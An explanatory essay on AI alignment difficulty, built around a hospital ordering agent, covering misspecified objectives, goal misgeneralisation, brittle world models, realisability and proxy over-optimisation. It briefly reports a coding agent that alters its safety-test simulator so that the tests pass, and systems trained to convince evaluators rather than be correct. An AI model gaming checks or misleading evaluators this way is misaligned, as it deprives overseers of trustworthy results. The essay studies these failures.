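# Why AI alignment is hard: complex environments and brittle learned models of the world

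## What can go wrong between an instruction and an outcome

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems behave in line with what people intend and value. This definition follows Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), who add in their survey *AI Alignment* that alignment concerns a system's objectives more than its capabilities. Much of the difficulty comes from the world in which the system has to work. It learns a partial model of how things behave from a limited set of examples, then acts in surroundings larger and more varied than the examples covered. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, regards this as the most fundamental obstacle because the agent and its surroundings are both complex and changing, so nobody can anticipate every situation the agent will meet.

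An instruction can fail at several points before it produces an outcome. Suppose a hospital has an AI system order its medicines and tells it, in some form, to keep patients supplied. One night an antidote runs out. Finding out why the system did something other than what it was told means tracing each step from the stock on the shelf to the order form.

### From the state of the world to an action

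An *agent* is a system that repeatedly acts on its surroundings and observes the results. Its *environment* is everything outside it that its actions affect and its observations come from. The ordering system's environment includes the shelves, suppliers, nurses and patients, as well as the database it reads.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, breaks the traffic between the two into steps. The environment is in some state: four vials of the antidote stand on the shelf. The agent receives an observation that derives from this state, say a database entry, and uses it to update an internal state. A *policy*, which is a rule that assigns an action to each internal state, then picks what to do: order twenty vials, or order none. In symbols,

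zₜ₊₁ = SU(zₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁) and aₜ = π(zₜ),

where o is the observation, z the internal state, a the action, SU the updating rule and π the policy. The true state of the world appears in neither formula. It reaches the action only through the observation, and an agent with incomplete or noisy sensors has to act on an estimate, as *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes. Textbook problems often assume this gap away by letting the observation reveal the whole state, in which case the agent's picture of the world cannot be wrong.

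After forming a picture of the world, an agent estimates what is good before it acts. A *reward* is a number that scores an action taken in a given state, and the usual aim in reinforcement learning is to find a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over time. In Murphy's diagram of the loop, the agent computes the reward itself by comparing its internal state with its goal, so an error in its picture of the world also makes its evaluation wrong. If the database shows twelve vials but the shelf holds four, the agent scores the shelf as well stocked.

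That gives a chain of five links: the state of the world, the observation, the internal representation, the estimate of what is good, and the action. A *representation* is the internal state in which a model encodes its inputs and what it infers from them. The *world model* is the part of the representation that predicts how the environment behaves.

In some systems, an engineer can point to the links between an instruction and an outcome. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the example of PlaNet, a 2018 agent with three learned models. One estimates the current state from past observations and actions, a transition model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and a reward model estimates the reward in a state. To choose an action, PlaNet generates many possible action sequences, uses the transition model to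 predict what would follow from each, adds up the estimated rewards, and refines its plan accordingly. A large language model, the kind of network behind most current agents, is not divided into such parts. If it predicts and evaluates outcomes, it does so implicitly, within a single set of weights. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how far such networks plan in this way.

### Training and the terms that go with it

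Instead of writing these policies by hand, developers produce them by *training*, which adjusts a network's parameters, often billions of numbers, until its outputs score well on a set of examples or earn high reward. The *specification* is whatever conveys the intended behaviour to the system: a reward function, labels, examples, instructions or written principles. Part of a language model's specification commonly comes from human feedback. People judge outputs, and a reward function learned from those judgements scores the model's outputs. Very often the specification contains a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of what people want. For example, the hospital wants no patient to go without medicine, but it can more easily count the share of requests that the pharmacy fills.

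*Generalisation* is applying learned behaviour in situations outside the training data. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the data came from and how often each occurs. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. A new ward with unfamiliar patients causes one. A representation is *brittle* if it is accurate on familiar inputs but badly wrong after a change that leaves the task the same for a person. If the supplier starts listing the antidote in packs of five, a pharmacist adjusts immediately, but an agent with a brittle representation may order five times too much.

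A hospital is also an *open-ended* environment, where new kinds of situation keep arising that nobody listed or sampled beforehand. An agent's *ontology* is the set of kinds of thing and properties its model uses to describe the world. An ordering system's ontology might well include items, quantities and delivery dates but not patients. These problems can all increase *regret*, which is how much worse a policy does than the best available one, judged by the true objective rather than the proxy.

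Researchers in this field use words like *goal* and *belief* as shorthand. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing some task well, without requiring the model to have an inner desire. Some researchers also use *alignment* in the narrower sense of *intent alignment*, which means trying to do what the principal (the person or body the system acts for) wants, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

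### One empty shelf, four faults

The antidote has run out, and a patient needs it. Four quite different histories could lie behind the empty shelf.

In one of them, the hospital stated the objective wrongly. It scored the agent on the share of all requests filled, minus the money tied up in stock. Wards ask for the antidote three times a month and for painkillers hundreds of times a day, so stocking the expensive antidote added almost nothing to the score, and the agent scored higher by letting it run out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this goal misspecification. It cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without improving the answers.

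An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct objective. For example, a hospital might train an agent to manage its medicine stock, scoring each shortage by the harm it would do to patients. If the urgent medicines in the training records were also the ones that left the shelf fastest, the agent could earn a full score by learning to keep fast-moving items in stock. When the hospital then opened a poisons unit, whose antidotes are urgent but slow-moving, the agent would still prioritise fast-moving items. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, an unintended goal that fitted correct training feedback.

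An agent with the right goal can still have a false picture of its environment. A night nurse took eight of the twelve vials of antidote to another ward and told the pharmacist only by telephone, so the database still showed twelve. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes this hazard. Medical staff often pass on key information by word of mouth, and a system that reads only the digital records misses it. The picture can also be wrong when every record is accurate. In *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark in which language-model agents run vending machines, demand is unknown at the start, and the sales an agent observes depend on what it chose to stock. Similarly, a pharmacy that has run out of the antidote dispenses none, and an agent that treats dispensing figures as a measure of demand will infer that nobody needs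 it.

Finally, an agent may have the right goal and an accurate picture of the world but still act erratically. Here, the agent had the correct count and a sound plan to order twenty vials, but it entered 2 in one of that week's several hundred orders. If the week were rerun, it would probably enter 20. Language models can make this kind of error because they usually choose their words partly at random. It could not happen to an agent like the one modelled in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026), whose action follows from its beliefs and values by a fixed rule.

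| Fault | Where it sits | What emptied the shelf | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated objective | The specification, before the chain begins | The score gave a rarely requested antidote almost no weight | The score as written rates running out above ordering |
| Mislearned goal | The estimate of what is good | The agent learned to stock fast-moving items | The score rates running out as worse; the agent predicts the shortage and still does not order |
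| False picture | The observation or the representation | The database showed twelve vials, the shelf held four | The agent orders once it has the true count |
| Erratic execution | The step to the action | The agent entered 2 for 20 | Most reruns from the same inputs order enough |

The empty shelf doesn't show which row applies. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that a harmful outcome cannot by itself establish misalignment, because an aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. He also warns against working out the intention afterwards, since almost any harm can then pass for "unintended". He draws on negligence law, which judges an act by what was knowable at the time. By that standard, the hospital would have to write down in advance how it wants the agent to treat rare, costly, urgent medicines. Without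 that record, nobody can later tell whether the scoring rule failed to express the hospital's wishes or the hospital has since changed its mind.

The obvious first test is to rerun the week, if the hospital has kept the inputs. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) does something similar on a large scale. It draws at least 30 samples for most questions and splits a model's error into bias, which recurs across samples, and variance, which does not. It interprets bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective. The hospital case suggests caution about that interpretation, because an agent with a wrong stock count will fail the same way every time, however good its goal. Consistent failure rules out erratic execution but not the other three faults.

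Supplying the true count then identifies the false picture as the cause, but if the database was right all along and the agent encoded it badly, the investigator has to check the agent's own forecast as well as its inputs. If the forecast is right and the order still does not go out, the investigator has to compare the agent's choice with the specification, which can be difficult. Ji and colleagues discuss language models that are trained to be helpful and harmless but sometimes give detailed harmful answers. If the people grading such answers would have marked them down, the model learned the wrong goal. If the graders gave high marks to whatever seemed most helpful, the feedback was at fault. To tell which happened, the investigator needs the marks the graders actually gave, which may differ from their guidelines.

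Several faults can also combine. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) allows that a goal may be imperfectly specified and then also generalise badly, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the two kinds of failure amplifying each other. *Vending-Bench* (2025), an earlier simulation of a vending business, records a case similar to the hospital's. In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet believed its orders had arrived before they had, and its instructions to restock the machine failed. It looked for a support team that did not exist, gave formal notice that the business was closing, and later sent an emergency message about unauthorised fees. The trouble began with the false belief about deliveries. But the same model managed the machine well in its best run, so the belief probably arose in only some runs,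 and treating the whole episode as one fault would oversimplify it. Stock control remains difficult for such agents. In *AutoVend*, four of five did worse than a rule-based method, but their low scores do not identify the fault either.

### Why the difference matters

Each fault needs a different repair. A misstated objective needs a better specification. A mislearned goal needs training that includes cases in which urgent medicines move slowly, but the specification can stay the same. For mistakes caused by missing knowledge, Shah, Irpan and colleagues recommend more capable systems, checks on each action before it takes effect, and deployment in stages. Combining several attempts can partly correct erratic execution; Hägele and colleagues found that it made the remaining errors less erratic. The wrong repair can make matters worse. In an example from Ngo and colleagues, an agent plans with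 a learned transition model and a biased reward model, and improving the transition model could make it plan more competently towards the wrong goal. In the hospital, better forecasts would correct the agent with the false stock count, but they would also make the agent with the misstated objective more effective at running the antidote down to nothing.

People who disagree about the difficulty of alignment often have different faults in mind. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the whole problem as the gap between what people want and the proxy that training optimises, which excludes a wrong stock count. Großmann holds that judging alignment by its consequences requires an accurate world model, which is one of his reasons for thinking alignment ill-defined. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of capable systems to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit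 of a bad goal. Shah, Irpan and colleagues classify harm that the system did not know it would cause as "mistakes" and set it aside, because they judge severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misalignment. Their distinction does not exactly match the one between goals and beliefs. They count a trading system as misaligned if training has led it to "honestly believe" that its own fraud is legitimate, because the false belief comes from training. The empty shelf would count as a mistake, because the system's false belief came from the nurse's unrecorded telephone call.

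## Open-ended environments and models smaller than the world

The hospital could prevent another unrecorded telephone call by making nurses log every transfer between wards. That would close one gap in the ordering system's model of the hospital. Whether anyone could close all the gaps depends on the kind of environment the system works in and how much of it the model can represent.

### What makes an environment complex

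People call an environment complex for several reasons, and some cause far more trouble than others. The most obvious is a large number of possible states, which is often harmless by itself. A pharmacy that stocks 300 medicines, each at one of ten levels, has 10³⁰⁰ possible stock states. But how many painkillers to order hardly depends on the stock of eye drops, so a policy can treat each medicine separately and handle only 3,000 cases.

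Partial observation is a bigger problem because it makes different states look the same. The database entry showed twelve vials whether the shelf held twelve or four. An agent can sometimes tell such states apart by remembering earlier observations, but only if the difference affected those observations.

The environment may also change while the agent works in it, as when suppliers merge or doctors switch to a new drug. *Continual reinforcement learning* is the study of agents in environments that never stop changing. According to *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), models with a finite number of hidden states cannot capture these environments.

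Other agents respond to what the system does and to what they expect it to do. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of human drivers who anticipate how an autonomous car will drive. A supplier that notices the ordering system always accepts the first quote can raise its quotes. The price then depends on the rule the system follows, and the system can't discover this by comparing one accepted quote with the next. Großmann expects such interactions to become a major source of harm, because feedback loops between people and machines can produce bad outcomes even when no single system is misaligned.

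Finally, new kinds of events keep arising in an open-ended environment. For example, a cyberattack might take the stock database offline, or a regulator might order hospitals to share their antidotes. The designers had no category for such events, so they differ from rare states on a known list.

Even a small artificial world can be hard to predict when several of these properties combine. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could predict the development of simulated worlds with other actors, given incomplete information. Without intermediate feedback, GLM 5.3 Flash, Qwen-3.8 Flash and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash scored between 0.315 and 0.395, where 1 means predicting every change correctly. Half the test conditions left details of the rules unspecified, so the scores partly reflect missing information rather than poor reasoning, though an agent in a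 hospital would also be missing information.

### Estimating how often something new turns up

The Good–Turing estimate, developed by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, gives a rough idea of how often new kinds of event will occur, even though nobody can list those kinds in advance. Suppose the hospital has logged 10,000 situations, and 300 of them are the only example of their kind. If any one of those 300 were removed from the log, its kind would not appear among the other 9,999. This would be true of none of the other situations, so the next situation has a chance of about 300/10,000, or 3%, of belonging to a kind that is not in the log. A system that handled 1,000 tasks a day, and whose training stopped with the log, would meet about 30 such tasks a day, however long it ran.

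The estimate assumes that situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which isn't true in hospitals. An epidemic brings hundreds of related cases at once, so new kinds of situations may arrive in bursts separated by quiet weeks. If the environment changes, or if people adapt to the system, an estimate based on the log can be too low.

The figure also depends on how finely the hospital sorts its log. Here, two situations count as the same kind only if they call for the same response. The system won't necessarily fail at a task of a new kind, and it might handle most of the 30 well.

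### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

More logging would shrink the 3%, but it would not help a learner that can't represent the pattern in the log. A learning problem is *realisable* if the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner can represent. Much of the theory assumes realisability. For example, a Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises these probabilities as evidence arrives. Theorists usually assume that the true hypothesis starts with a probability above zero.

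*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why an agent that is part of the world it models can't count on having an exact model of that world. If the agent is a hospital's ordering system, an exact model of the hospital would have to include the computer the agent runs on, and therefore the model itself in every detail, as well as everything else in the building. The agent's model of itself would already be as big as the whole agent, leaving no room for the rest of the hospital.

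A short description can specify a very large thing, so an agent smaller than the world might know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions, as Demski and Garrabrant accept. But it could work out only some of the consequences, and only roughly. A Bayesian learner needs each hypothesis to assign definite probabilities to what the learner will observe. If the agent can't compute what a hypothesis predicts, it can't tell whether an observation counts for or against it.

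Other agents make the world harder to model. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a mapmaker who cannot draw an accurate map of an unfinished road because the builders look at the map and build the road to prove it wrong.

A biased coin shows what can happen when the possibilities a learner considers don't include the truth. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the learner considers only 40% and 90%, and starts with equal confidence in each. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 90% by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, while each tail multiplies the odds in favour of 40% by 0.6/0.1, or 6. A typical run of ten tosses has six heads and four tails, which together multiply the odds in favour of 40% by 6⁴/2.25⁶, or about 10. After 100 typical tosses, the learner's odds favour 40% by about ten billion to one.

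The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under fairly general conditions, a Bayesian learner without the truth among its hypotheses settles on the closest one. The relevant distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how much worse a hypothesis predicts, on average, than the truth would:

D(60% ‖ 40%) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.081

D(60% ‖ 90%) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.311

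The 40% hypothesis is closer because the 90% hypothesis makes tails rare, and this coin lands tails often.

Suppose the learner can now make a one-dollar bet at even money on every toss. It bets on tails because it predicts an average gain of 20 cents a toss, but it loses an average of 20 cents instead. If it had used the 90% hypothesis, which predicts the tosses less accurately, it would have bet on heads and gained an average of 20 cents. Its regret therefore grows by an average of 40 cents a toss, without limit.

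Demski and Garrabrant explain that a Bayesian learner's total prediction loss can exceed that of any one of its hypotheses by at most ln(1/p), where p is the probability it initially gave that hypothesis. For this learner, the limit is ln 2, or about 0.69 over the whole run of tosses, so it predicts almost as well as its best hypothesis even while steadily losing money. They add that without realisability, a learner's probabilities may also be badly calibrated or swing back and forth forever. A coin that landed heads about 68.8% of the time would cause such swings, because both hypotheses would fit it equally well.

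The gap between predicting well and acting well also appears in AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed. AIXI considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. Its predictions have a similar guarantee, but the optimality results that Demski and Garrabrant review for its actions all assume realisability. AIXI is also uncomputable, so no real machine could run it.

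The coin learner needs more hypotheses. If it considered every fixed rate from 0 to 100%, it would find 60%. But if a coin strictly alternated between heads and tails, it would settle on 50% and miss the pattern. A more general precaution is to check the learner's favourite hypothesis against the data. A learner that is sure of 40% should expect about 40 heads in 100 tosses, and 60 is four standard deviations too many. Bayes' rule can't reveal this mismatch, because it compares the hypotheses only with one another. The learner can use the check to detect that something is wrong, but not to work out what to believe instead.

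Aryal and colleagues try a different remedy, *infra-Bayesianism*. Their agent can leave some hypotheses unweighted and choose the action with the best worst case among them. A simplified version that kept both coin hypotheses open would decline to bet if it could, because at worst betting on heads would lose 20 cents a toss and betting on tails would lose 80. It would miss the profit on heads but avoid the Bayesian learner's losses.

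The protection covers the 60% coin because 60% lies between the two hypotheses. It would not cover a coin that landed heads 20% of the time, where a bet on heads loses 60 cents on average. The method still assumes that the truth lies within the range the list spans, but that is easier to satisfy than requiring the truth to be on the list. Aryal and colleagues report that such learners have lower worst-case regret than classical learners, though only in very simple problems where the environment has no changing state.

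### The big world hypothesis

Neural networks don't keep an explicit list of hypotheses, but their limited size raises a similar problem. Khurram Javed set out the *big world hypothesis* in a talk described by Amii (2023), a Canadian research institute, and later developed it with Richard Sutton. The hypothesis is that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and that the agent cannot represent the best policy even with unlimited data.

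An agent smaller than its world has to choose what to remember. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the task as taking in, keeping and discarding the right information. The right information changes as the agent moves through the world, so the best use of a small memory may be to keep relearning. But developers typically train an agent, stop its learning and then deploy it with a fixed policy, as *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) observes.

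In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) prove that, in one sense, an agent can't escape the problem by being larger. They model the agent as a machine running inside its environment, much as a pattern of cells can carry out a computation inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid that evolves by simple local rules. The agent occupies a finite part of an unbounded environment, so however large it is, there are always sequences of inputs and outputs that it can't produce. The proof leaves open whether anyone needs the missing behaviours. An ordering system that can't produce every conceivable sequence of orders might still produce all the useful ones.

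Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could. But the theorem applies to agents that seek *interactivity*, which they define as future behaviour that is complex yet predictable from past experience. In the version they use for learning agents, the score is how much continued learning reduces prediction error, so an agent that stops learning gets zero by definition. An agent that aims to keep a pharmacy stocked needs to keep learning only if its surroundings keep changing in ways that matter for stock.

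Their experiment provides better evidence about the effect of size. They trained networks to seek interactivity when the agent could observe only its own actions. Deep networks with the usual nonlinear units failed to sustain interactivity. Deep linear networks sustained it and improved considerably as the researchers added layers, so extra capacity helped a learner that could already keep adapting.

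### The argument from complexity

These results contribute to a general argument for why alignment is hard. The argument relies on *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner favour one rule over another that fits its data equally well.

1. No finite training set or test covers an open-ended environment.
2. In the cases that the data leave uncovered, the learner's inductive bias settles what it does.
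3. Nothing guarantees that this bias matches what people want.
4. So good behaviour in training and tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour in use.

Safety does not require training data to include every possible situation, which is trivially impossible in an open-ended environment. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and engineers trust it after testing a tiny fraction of them because they can also prove that it follows the rule for addition. But the training data do need to include every kind of situation that needs a different response, and in an open-ended environment they don't. Nor does anyone have a complete rule for good hospital management that engineers could prove a system follows.

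Inductive bias settles the remaining cases only if the agent has to act on what it has already learned. It could instead ask a pharmacist or wait for more evidence, which is a good reason to build systems that defer to people. But the agent first has to recognise that a case is unfamiliar. The coin learner was more confident in its mistake after a hundred tosses than after ten, so it would have seen no reason to ask.

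Most of the disagreement is about how well the learner's bias matches what people want. Pessimists sometimes cite *no-free-lunch theorems*. In one, David Wolpert proved that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no classification problems. If that described the real world, we couldn't trust any learner beyond its data.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give a strong reason to think that it doesn't. The average in Wolpert's theorem counts every possible labelling of the examples equally, and almost all of these labellings are random noise. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of data, the length of the shortest program that produces it, measures how patterned the string is. At most about one in 500,000 random strings can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Real datasets can be compressed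 far more than that, and neural networks are biased towards the same sort of simplicity.

They show this by rearranging tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into the shape of pictures. Networks built for images still learned rules from this data that carried over to new examples. They also found that GPT-3, an early large language model, favoured simple number sequences, as did language models with random, untrained weights.

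Simplicity also explains why a vast environment need not require vast amounts of data. For a rule that a program of K bits can express, Goldblum and colleagues give a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ:

error on new examples ≤ error in training + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of training examples. With a 1,000-bit rule, 100,000 examples and δ = 1%, the two error rates differ by at most about 6 percentage points. The number of possible situations doesn't appear in the formula at all. The world is structured, learners favour structure, and so a learner can usually be right about cases it has never seen. If this were false, machine learning would hardly work, and neither would human learning.

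I think this defeats any version of the argument that rests on the sheer number of possible situations.

The bound assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data. Goldblum and colleagues treat failures on other kinds of data as a separate matter, and different bounds apply when the distribution changes.

The other gap concerns values. Structure in the world helps a learner make accurate predictions more reliably than it helps the learner acquire the right goals. If the ordering system wrongly predicts that a delivery will arrive on Tuesday, the error shows up in the data without any extra work, but nothing in the data reveals that the system gives patients too little weight. The agent that learned to stock fast-moving items could make the same forecasts as one that aims to prevent harm, and no record of shelves or deliveries could show which aim is right. Only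 human judgement can settle that, and people judge far fewer cases than the world supplies. A learner's preference for simplicity may even favour the wrong aim, because "stock what moves fast" is a simpler rule than "prevent harm to patients".

What people want also follows patterns, and a model that learns to predict human writing will pick up many of them. *Alignment via Generalization* proposes to reduce alignment entirely to generalisation. If this works, results about structure would help with values too, but the paper acknowledges that a general theory with useful guarantees is still missing. Structure makes it likely that a capable model can work out what people want in ordinary cases, but training may not make the model act on that knowledge. A model could accurately predict what a pharmacist would want and still act on something else.

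An imperfect match doesn't always lead to disaster either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) derives conditions under which an agent with catastrophic values can get past an alignment technique. These conditions depend on the true values and the technique's accuracy. The argument from complexity therefore establishes that tests can't provide a guarantee, but showing that failure is likely would require further evidence about how often learners go wrong in new cases and how much harm results.

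### Settling for bounded alignment

If no guarantee is available, one response is to accept a weaker standard. Minai proposes *bounded alignment*, by analogy with bounded rationality, the idea that real decision-makers settle for good enough choices. An agent is boundedly aligned if almost everyone it affects would find its behaviour acceptable almost all the time, even if it isn't the best possible. Minai thinks we should expect no more of a generally intelligent machine than of well-behaved people and trained animals.

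Minai's case rests on a trade-off between safety and usefulness. A robot that works in a nursing home will meet situations nobody planned for, so it needs to set its own subgoals, improvise and keep learning. Those same abilities would let it deceive, disobey or cause harm, so Minai concludes that a useful agent can't be perfectly aligned. That doesn't quite follow, since a surgeon's skill makes her able to kill a patient without making her want to. The trade-off does show that designers can't make a useful agent safe simply by removing its ability to do harm.

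Minai's point about learning is harder to answer. An agent that keeps learning after release may lose the good behaviour it had, so its safety test results gradually go out of date. If its developers stop it learning, the tests remain valid for the conditions they covered, but the agent falls behind as the world changes. He suggests teaching values in stages from the start of training, as with children, rather than adding them to a finished model, and building agents enough like living creatures that people can understand them. He offers no experiment to show that values learned this way would last, and accepts that they could fail under stress, as they do in people.

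We also need to put a number on "almost always". Suppose the hospital's system handles its 970 familiar tasks each day without fault but goes badly wrong on one of the 30 new ones. It behaves acceptably 99.9% of the time but still causes a serious failure every day, on the kind of task where staff have the least experience to help them notice.

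## Why stated objectives leave things out

When one of those unfamiliar tasks comes up, the ordering system's objective still applies, because a scoring rule gives a number to every outcome, including ones its designers never imagined. But the designers chose the rule with familiar cases in mind, so in an unfamiliar case the number may have little to do with what they want.

The gap between a specification and what people want is the set of outcome pairs that the two rank differently. Suppose R̂ is the specified score, and R is the score the hospital would give if it could see each outcome and fully understand it. There is a gap wherever

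R̂(a) ≥ R̂(b) but R(a) < R(b).

A specification is *incomplete* if a gap like this arises because something people care about has no effect on the score. For example, a score based on filled requests gives the same mark to a pharmacy that restocks normally and to one that buys up all the antidote in the region, leaving a neighbouring hospital with none. A system that had learned this score perfectly would have no reason to prefer the first. (A score learned from human judgements can also be wrong simply because the judgements cover only some situations.)

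### Where the gaps come from

People leave some things out of an objective because everyone takes them for granted. Researchers who tried to describe everyday actions in formal logic ran into two versions of this problem. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the *frame problem*, which is that a logical description of an action has to cover what the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. If ordering adds twenty vials to the shelf, it doesn't follow logically that the painkillers are still there. McCarthy later described the *qualification problem*, which concerns the conditions an action depends on. To cross a river in a rowing boat, you need oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and there are always more conditions to add.

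Stated objectives leave out the same two things, what should stay unchanged and what conditions the request depends on. A hospital that asks for twenty vials also wants its budget and its neighbour's supplies left roughly as they were. It wants the vials only if they are genuine and in date, and only while it still treats poisonings. Logicians eventually found workable ways to express that things stay the same by default, but that default doesn't work for objectives. Every order spends money and leaves less for other buyers, so an agent that had to leave everything else unchanged couldn't order anything, and someone has to work out which side effects matter.

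Other omissions occur because thinking ahead takes effort. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the specification of an AI system to a contract, which can't cover everything that might happen. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, attribute the gaps in contracts partly to mistakes, terms that are hard to enforce, and the expense of thinking and drafting. Similarly, AI designers make mistakes, some of what they value is hard to measure, and engineering costs money.

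Even a careful author can't cover every case. If a case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of arising each year and would cost £50,000, a clause covering it saves an average of £5 a year, which may not pay for the time spent writing it. Leaving out each of several thousand such cases can be sensible, even though one of them will probably happen eventually.

Incomplete contracts between people still work because law and custom supply implied terms. A pharmacist whose contract mentions only keeping the shelves full still knows not to steal stock. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore suggest building AI systems that can fill gaps as people do, instead of trying to write complete contracts.

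People also care about so many things that it is hard to list them all in an objective. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gave an example in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), which imagines a machine that makes chosen outcomes more likely. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks the machine to get her far away from it. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. If he adds that she must be alive, she might survive with terrible injuries, and he could keep adding conditions for a long time. Yudkowsky concluded that the machine would be safe only if it shared all the man's criteria for judging outcomes.

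Patching one omission often exposes another. *Why Agent Foundations?* retells a story about a Soviet factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number of nails, and huge, useless ones when they switched to weight. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a modern equivalent, a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can patch any particular failure once they know about it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

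They also try to calculate how much information a safe objective would need. They consider a very capable agent that pursues a fixed score for outcomes, and call its performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold, v. Their main result is

bits of information about what people want ≥ (1/p) × D(v ‖ w).

Here, p is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. The smaller p is, the more fallback outcomes the objective has to cover. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the coin example, now measured in bits, and w is roughly how well an agent would do, by human standards, if it optimised an arbitrary objective.

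How demanding the bound is depends on the numbers. With v = 0.5, w = 0.01 and p = one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits, and the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits. That is about 290 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. Their theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome teaches the agent nothing about any other. They relax this assumption by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of outcomes but not between them, which is still much less structure than human preferences have. The result is a good argument against writing out a complete objective by hand, but a weaker one against learning it from a large amount of data.

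Some gaps in a stated objective can't be filled correctly because people have no settled preference. Maier, Maier and David (2025) point out in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that people's preferences are vague and depend on context, and that experiments find systematic inconsistencies in individuals' choices. If pharmacists can't decide how much a rare antidote is worth, drafting the objective more carefully won't settle the question.

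### Why an omission gets worse under optimisation

Leaving something out of a proxy may do little harm until an agent optimizes the proxy strongly. Suppose a hospital divides 100 units of money between medicines, x, and staff training, y. The true value of the result is ln x + ln y, but the proxy counts only x. The logarithms mean that each extra unit spent on either good adds less value than the one before, and that the true value falls without limit as either amount approaches zero.

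| Medicines (x, the proxy) | Training (y) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 6.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

If the hospital starts with 10 units of medicines, the proxy and the true value rise together until it reaches an even split. Anyone who checked the proxy before that point would conclude that it worked well. After that, every gain in the proxy lowers the true value, and each additional unit of medicines lowers it by more than the last. Increasing medicines from 99 to 99.9 units raises the proxy by less than 1% but lowers the true value by 2.3. Each further tenfold cut in training lowers it by about another 2.3, so the true value falls without limit as training approaches zero.

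The agent takes money from the training budget to buy medicines because the score doesn't measure what the cuts destroy. A weak optimiser might never get past the even split, while a stronger one would choose a row further down the table.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. An agent is given a proxy objective that counts only some of these attributes, and it pushes the proxy towards its highest attainable value. They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level.

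That might be harmless if the omitted attributes didn't matter much, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition. For any level of value we choose, the set of states that resources allow and that are at least that good must be *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. They prove that this condition holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy eventually drives true value below any level we name, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. The two-good example satisfies the condition if we measure each good by its logarithm, which can fall without limit.

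The paper illustrates the result with a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but the designers put only the first two into the score. Overall value rises at first, levels off, then falls below where it started. The same eventually happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

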